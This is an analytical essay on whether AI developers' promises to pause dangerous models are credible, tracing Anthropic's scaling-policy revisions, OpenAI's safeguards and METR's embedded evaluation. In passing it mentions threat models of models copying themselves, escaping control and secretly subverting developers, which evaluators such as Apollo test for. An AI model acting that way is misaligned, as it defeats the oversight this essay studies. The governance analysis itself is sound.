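Anthropic published the activation report and a redacted version of its assessment of the filters, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The assessment describes a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and each took an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic noted that the challenge tested earlier filters, and that the ones in its product were smaller and might be weaker.

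Outsiders could verify much of this. Anyone with access to Claude could see what it blocked, and skilled attackers could apply to test its defenses for money. Auditors had certified Anthropic's general security against several industry standards. But outsiders could not inspect the limits on outgoing data or count the security staff. The company also withheld details of the attacks it worried about most, for fear that publishing them would inspire attempts.

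Anthropic wrote the standard it had to meet, interpreted it, and judged that it had met it. The policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which Anthropic took to mean placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged stricter interpretations but rejected them, partly because it considered the burden too great for the benefit. It also provisionally set aside threats that would need only a short exchange with the model. These may all be sensible choices, and Anthropic deserves credit for explaining them publicly.

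### OpenAI's first "High" model

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. In June 2025 it had announced a plan for biology safeguards as its models approached the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework (Werner, 2025, *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*). On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI product to receive that classification, according to Fortune (2025).

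A model counts as High in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but treated it as High as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent got four questions out of ten right on one difficult biology test, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Scores like these are hard to interpret because, as OpenAI itself noted, an agent that can search the web may find an answer instead of working it out.

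ChatGPT Agent refused requests related to bioweapons, and OpenAI monitored prompts in real time, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision to act without proof, the outside testing and the detailed system card. It called the approach industry-leading. OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model the same way shortly afterwards.

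The two decisions are better evidence than the frameworks alone. Each company had an ambiguous result and could have announced that its model was below the threshold, and no outsider could have proved it wrong. Both chose the more demanding interpretation, as one would expect from companies that take their thresholds seriously. But both also had safeguards ready, so they gave up little by being cautious.

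The ambiguity also makes a threshold less useful as a standard for reproach, because people can't easily accuse a company of crossing a line that nobody can locate. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Slower studies in real laboratories also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were out before the studies finished.

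### Paying for protection or giving up a release

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI activated its High safeguards when it launched ChatGPT agent, so neither company gave up a release. These cases show that both companies would spend money to protect a product they were about to sell. They don't show what either would have done if the filters had failed a week before the launch.

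Defenders of this view can reply that a launch with safeguards means the policy worked. METR said such a policy "commits an AI developer to succeed" at protection if it wants to keep building more capable models. The prospect of a halt is meant to get the safeguards finished. Anthropic calls this a forcing function, because staff build safeguards faster when they treat them as requirements for a launch. On this account, the staff's behavior is evidence that the company was willing to halt. They know their managers much better than outsiders do, and if they had expected the launch to go ahead regardless, they would probably have let work on the filters fall behind.

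This is a reasonable answer, but the behaviour has other explanations. Staff may hurry because missing a public target would embarrass their bosses, even if they expect the launch to go ahead anyway. Any AI company also has commercial reasons to keep its chatbot from helping terrorists. The costs were also modest. Anthropic said it had managed ASL-3 "at reasonable costs" and doubted whether it could meet the higher levels alone.

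Commercial interest explains the timing less easily, because Anthropic committed itself to the stricter protections before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 would need them. A company interested only in sales could have waited for the results and then argued, correctly, that they were inconclusive. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Such sacrifices would answer the objection much better than ASL-3 does if outsiders could check how large they were.

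Defenders of this view also promised less than their critics sometimes assume. Karnofsky, like METR, recommended an escape clause. His example would let a company stop following its commitments if another developer that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. A framework with such a clause can show at most that a developer would halt while its closest rivals were also being careful.

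Anthropic's later revision of its policy fits a modest version of the view. In February 2026 it turned some of its unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. But it still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic kept the commitment for which it had already built the safeguards, and loosened commitments that depended on safeguards it did not know how to build. Someone who looked at the company's preparations in 2025 could have guessed which commitments would last.

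## The view that promises to halt give way when they become expensive

Sceptics judge the same revision more harshly, arguing that a company that had only ever meant to keep the promises that were easy to keep would have changed its policy the same way.

Their argument rests on how much of the process a developer controls. The developer sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can amend the policy if it dislikes that result. At each step it can avoid a halt without openly breaking its commitment. For example, a weak test makes a model look less capable than it is. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Anthropic deserves some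 credit for reporting the problem, but outsiders had to rely on the company to tell them.

The same people can also hold several of these powers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether safeguards were good enough and proposed changes to the policy. The board had to approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission.

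If the sceptics are right, a developer would loosen its promises as its models approach the thresholds, especially the promises that would be most burdensome to keep. A developer that was honestly learning from experience would probably tighten some rules and relax others. Anthropic is the easiest developer to check because it published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

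### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was the firmest. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It expected the ASL-3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". It wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, but only after consulting governments.

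Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) renewed the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but relaxed some of the details. Under the 2023 rules, a model would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards by succeeding at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. From October 2024, the same ability led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought it warranted those safeguards. The company also extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after overrunning the old limit by three days. But it also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

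The May 2025 version had the most specific instructions for a halt. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not protect them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic added that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

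By then Anthropic had softened its position on rivals. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The timing of another change looks worse. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and certified that it had met the standard. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, ASL-3 security had previously been required to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version's only amendment extended that exception to every sophisticated insider, meaning anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights,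 or could request it. The change may have been reasonable, since it is very hard to stop a trusted employee from stealing, but it also fits the sceptics' expectation that a company will drop the requirements that are very hard to meet.

In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it reached ASL-3, it had described the abilities that would trigger ASL-4 but left the safeguards for "a future update". Anthropic had already replaced the version of the policy that contained the promise, so this did not breach the policy then in force.

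Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the unconditional promise. It reduced the stricter safeguards to recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving what it called "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk from its model, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument about its own.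 It would then delay until its protections were as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. A halt would hurt Anthropic the most in that situation, which may also be the most likely one because the gaps between American developers are usually small.

| Version | When Anthropic would halt | How rivals affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Their dangerous models are no excuse, though an extreme emergency might be |
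| May 2025 | When neither the required safeguards nor equivalent temporary measures were in place | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival ignored equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | When it was clearly ahead, or when every close rival was demonstrably safe | Their position and conduct decide whether the promise applies |

The 2026 version also reversed the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic had to halt unless it could point to a reckless rival. Now it has to halt only if it has good evidence that no rival is close, or that all the close ones are safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Such uncertainty, which used to favour a halt, now favours carrying on.

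The timing fits the sceptics' prediction fairly well. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a research automation threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have added little burden, because it required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The next threshold required security that could stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic could foresee that requirement when it changed its promise, but did not yet have to meet it.

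Later amendments were smaller and more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its research threshold referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It said this did not significantly change the policy. But progress also depends on computing power, so productivity could double well before progress does, and the threshold was now higher than anyone who had read it as a measure of productivity would have assumed. Later that month Anthropic made the policy stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

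Anthropic also made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it did pause later in the year. But reserving the right to pause does not commit a developer to pausing.

### Rivals as a reason to carry on

OpenAI had a similar clause before Anthropic's 2026 revision. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

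In its February 2025 revision of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

A serious argument for such clauses is that a developer protects almost nobody by withholding advice that a terrorist can get from a rival's chatbot. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a model that escapes its developer's control adds danger however many other dangerous models exist. A rival's carelessness therefore gives a developer much less reason to take that risk itself.

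The clauses also interact, so the least careful company can in effect release the others from their commitments. If three developers each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor ships without them, and one of the three does so, the other two may relax their safeguards even though both would otherwise have kept their promises. OpenAI's condition limits the damage by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than those of the company it is responding to, but they could still end up much weaker than they were at the start.

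The promise that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 has no exception for cases where rivals do not halt. But each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so when a model reaches one, the company can comply either by halting or by raising the threshold.

Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic now plans for a case where it judges the risk from the industry's systems to be high but proceeds anyway, partly because its own contribution to it is small. It would have to explain its reasoning publicly and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few people who read the Seoul text in 2024 would have expected a risk to count as tolerable because rivals would impose it anyway, though a signatory might argue that it does.

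### How outsiders have scored the promises

In 2023 leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on these commitments against a detailed rubric, using what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

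A company that scored zero could have neglected its security or kept its methods private, and public disclosures don't show which. The White House commitments also contained no promise to halt. The study is therefore better evidence that companies poorly document fairly inexpensive promises than that they would break an expensive one.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the companies' promises in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion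 would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard.

Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could make or veto the decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. They warned that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risk against that of competitors.

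SaferAI graded documents, so it could not tell whether a company behaved better or worse than its framework required. Its scores mostly measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring takes judgement. The scores also cannot show how long a commitment will last. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve in December and replaced it in February.

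The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers on more than thirty indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and current harms. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its preparations against existential risks such as losing control of an advanced system.

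The index can cover conduct that SaferAI had to leave out, such as how a company treats whistleblowers. But a company's overall grade combines too many things to show whether the company would halt. None of these groups can observe the internal meetings where a company discusses delaying a launch and what the delay would cost. The low scores they give support the sceptics' claim that developers have left themselves room to back out, but don't show how often developers do so.

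### The case for changing the promise

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that its old promise could have made the world less safe. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, similarly told Time magazine that he saw little sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors pressed ahead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

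The company also said the plan behind its first policy had partly failed. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were ambiguous, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic was also in dispute with the government over military use of Claude. On the day it published the revision, the US defence secretary gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the company's limits, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

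Anthropic doubted that it could reach the higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which had judged that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A promise to halt until it had such security might have meant halting indefinitely.

Anthropic could have kept the old wording and quietly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily have met them. The company said it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. This is the best point in its favour, because a developer that cared only about appearances would probably have preferred the quiet option. Few outsiders could have judged whether a new security standard was strict enough.

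Anthropic replaced its old promise with new duties to publish. Every three to six months it must issue a risk report that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers, and it must admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It also publishes a roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an in-house system that could find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that it had done so in October, almost three months early. That counts against the idea that a company will ignore goals that don't bind it, though Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

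Karnofsky defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he argued that the policy had never been a binding promise, because the company had always been able to revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

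The 2025 footnote supports his account, but the 2023 version is harder to reconcile with it. In that version, Anthropic wrote that rivals' dangerous models did not excuse its own, and its exception was for an emergency much more extreme than ordinary competition. A critic on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly objected that if Anthropic had meant its commitment to depend on what others did, it could have written that. The critic called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

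Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was angry about the change but argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* that openly breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later or, worse, slipping in a change just before a release. He also thought that if Anthropic was never going to pause on its own, people were better off knowing that.

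He still thought Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Since Anthropic can change the plan at any time, he wrote, everything depends on trusting the company. He also relayed a test from Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, who said that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead.

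The critics have the stronger argument about what Anthropic promised. An escape clause is different from a policy that makes no promise in the hardest case, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the old promise and used the escape clause if that situation arose. Anthropic would reply that changing the rules under pressure, with a finished model waiting, would have looked much worse and been harder to do honestly. That is a fair reply, but in making it Anthropic would also concede that it expected to give way.

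### What one revision does to the next promise

How much a revision should reduce trust in a developer depends on how often a reliable developer would have made the same revision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 developers are reliable, meaning they would keep an expensive promise if circumstances had not changed. Of these 50, 15 openly revise a promise when they learn it was unworkable, and 1 breaks it in secret. Of the 50 unreliable developers, 30 revise openly and 10 break the promise in secret.

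An outsider who starts with even odds that a developer is reliable should lower that chance to 33 percent (15 in 45) after seeing an open revision, or to 9 percent (1 in 11) after discovering a secret breach. With these numbers, a revision substantially reduces trust in the developer, but much less than a breach does.

The calculation assumes that outsiders discover the breach. If they usually don't, a developer that wants to protect its reputation does better to keep quiet, especially if critics treat every open revision as a betrayal. Outsiders who want developers to be candid therefore have to judge an announced change less harshly than a hidden one, though they can still hold it against the developer.

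Anthropic's change should cast the most doubt on promises like the one it dropped, which the company can amend alone and won't have to keep until some distant time when doing so would be expensive. It should cast less doubt on the company's ASL-3 protections, which are already in place, and on its 14-day wait before using a new model for research, which applies to every advanced model. It should cast hardly any doubt on a promise that Anthropic could not change without someone else's consent.

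Other developers' promises probably become somewhat less credible too. Anthropic had the most detailed policy and had staked more of its reputation on restraint than any rival. If it concluded that it could not maintain an unconditional promise to halt, outsiders have reason to expect the same of companies that never sounded as firm.

Anthropic's record since then leaves its character unclear. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judged that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. In 2023, Anthropic made the promise years before keeping it required any sacrifice. In the steps it announced in November 2026, it delayed a training run first, and Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the company's new practices over time. That delay can't be undone, but until Anthropic formalises the practice,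 it is free not to delay another run.

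## The view that only outside inspection or law makes the promise believable

Anthropic is free not to delay next time, but that would matter less if outsiders could see what it was doing or penalise it for breaking its word. People who hold this view put little trust in judgments of a developer's character. They want promises that an inspector can check or a court can enforce, so that the promises would hold even if the company's leaders changed their minds.

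*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, argues that published principles give outsiders too little to hold a developer to. It asks developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be proved false and backed by evidence that other people can examine. "We did not train this model in September" qualifies if other people can read the records, but "We would halt a dangerous model" does not, because nobody can examine a future decision. The paper suggests sources of evidence including outside auditors, rewards for people who find flaws, logs of how a company built a system, and precise measurement of the computing power it used.

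Six years later, Amodei conceded much of the argument. He wrote in his November 2026 essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz quotes as conclusive. The admission partly serves Amodei's interests, since a law would also bind his competitors, but it comes from the head of the company with the most detailed voluntary policy in the industry.

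### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose a developer announces that it has stopped training a model because it did alarmingly well on a hacking test. To vouch for this, an inspector would start with the test results, including those for models the company has not disclosed. The inspector would also need to know how hard the testers had tried, because a developer can stay under a threshold by testing badly.

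An inspector could use training and internal deployment logs to check whether the halt took place. These logs record which jobs ran on which computers and which versions of a model staff were using. The inspector could tell from them whether the computers stood idle or were switched to a related project, and whether engineers kept using the half-trained model to write code.

The decision record would show why the company stopped. It would include who asked for the halt, what managers replied, and what the company's policy required on that day. It would also include any requests for a pause that managers turned down. Without the record, an inspector could confirm that a run had ended but not that safety was the reason.

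When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it used private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are probably the most valuable for verifying a halt, because their authors were not writing for an inspector.

An inspector can't guarantee that a company will halt a dangerous model in the future. But a company that expects an inspector to read its decision records will find it harder to break its promise quietly, and outsiders would learn of a breach much sooner.

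Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Her reasons were that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks that if an evaluator can only offer an opinion, the public needs to see the evidence behind it.

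Her objection applies more to the reasons for a halt than to the halt itself. Whether a training run stopped on a given day is a question of fact, but an inspector may be no better placed than the company to judge whether the model was dangerous enough that the run should have stopped.

### How METR got inside Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work several times before moving in, not always favorably. In May 2026, it assessed the claims about AI doing AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions.

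On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, in which six METR employees became embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. They have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Reuters story that CNA ran. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

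Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which provides employee-like access and much the same right to publish as the middle tier.

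Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

The two sides negotiated over this. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

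Anthropic has given METR some power to embarrass it, much as Schelling's kidnap victim gives the kidnapper a secret to hold. This does more to make Anthropic's promise believable than additional written policy would. Anthropic took on the commitment voluntarily, so it could presumably also end it, but outsiders would at least notice if METR's staff lost their access.

### What METR found, and how much readers could check

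On 5 November METR published the results of its deepest examination of Anthropic so far. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The October terms therefore did not apply. Under the older agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

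METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters for halts because Anthropic's policy promises delays only for models that could compress roughly two years of AI progress into one.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing, headcounts, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and it conducted about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

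METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI but stressed how uncertain that number was, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

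Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR also gave little weight to Anthropic employees' impression that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, because the impression came from quick Slack polls and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Inside access changed what the public knew about the acceleration. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR arrived at a higher one because it counted models that Anthropic had not released.

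METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public wording was not plainly false, so someone who had read only that version would have had no reason to object.

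The assessment also gave dates for work that outsiders could not see. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Readers could compare those dates with the training pause that Anthropic had disclosed in the summer and see that the pause had not stopped the company from completing successive models.

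METR then disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further, writing that on her reading of the policy Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

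This is about as useful as an inspector can be to someone judging an if-then commitment. METR, an outsider with access, said publicly that the developer's verdict on whether the condition had been met was doubtful. But METR could not determine the answer itself, because its confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it. The answer also depends on whose contribution the threshold is supposed to count. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone raises the rate of progress to only about 1.7 times the old rate.

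METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae, METR still acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, the outcome Cotra had warned against six weeks earlier.

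McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so add to the danger METR was worried about. The argument is self-serving but probably correct, because a document that explained how to double the pace of AI research would be valuable to every competitor.

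Redactions have not always been so heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access in early 2026 for a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because methods for faster research are a trade secret in a way that a model's misbehaviour is not. An inspector could probably say a good deal about a halt for the same reason, since the dates when a run stopped and restarted would help a rival very little.

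METR's assessment did not examine whether Anthropic would stop a dangerous model. METR's embedded staff could in principle check the training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, which would test inspection more directly than anything METR has published so far.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of the pledge.

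| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
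| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to what Brundage and his co-authors had in mind. Apollo will test four specific claims, each of which could turn out false: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

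A more troubling condition is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest. But if an engineer told Apollo that managers had overruled a request to stop a run, Apollo could publish that only with OpenAI's confirmation or records of its own, and its assignment does not cover such records.

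None of the four assessments covers the decision record. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators have no access to Slack, can talk only to certain staff, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may well discover that a model is dangerous, but they cannot report whether OpenAI would halt it or whether it had refused to halt an earlier one. OpenAI described the agreements as a pilot and plans broader work with Transluce in early 2027, so the gap with Anthropic may narrow.

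### Six people, chosen by the company they inspect

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He argued that six people with an employee's access will also have to deal with the large volume of documents employees receive, and will spend most of their time keeping up. He called the arrangement a pilot and said people should treat its findings accordingly.

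A team of six can't audit everything a frontier developer does. METR needed eleven weeks to study a single question and still lacked confidence in parts of the answer. But checking whether a developer has halted training is easier, because a developer has few very large training runs at a time, and an inspector who knows about them can watch for one that should have stopped. A small team can also deter misconduct it would probably miss, if managers can't predict which files it will open.

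The choice of evaluator is a harder problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI pick the organisations that inspect them. A company could pick a lenient reviewer, or an honest reviewer could become lenient to keep its access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but it relies on AI companies for free access to their models and would have little to study without their cooperation.

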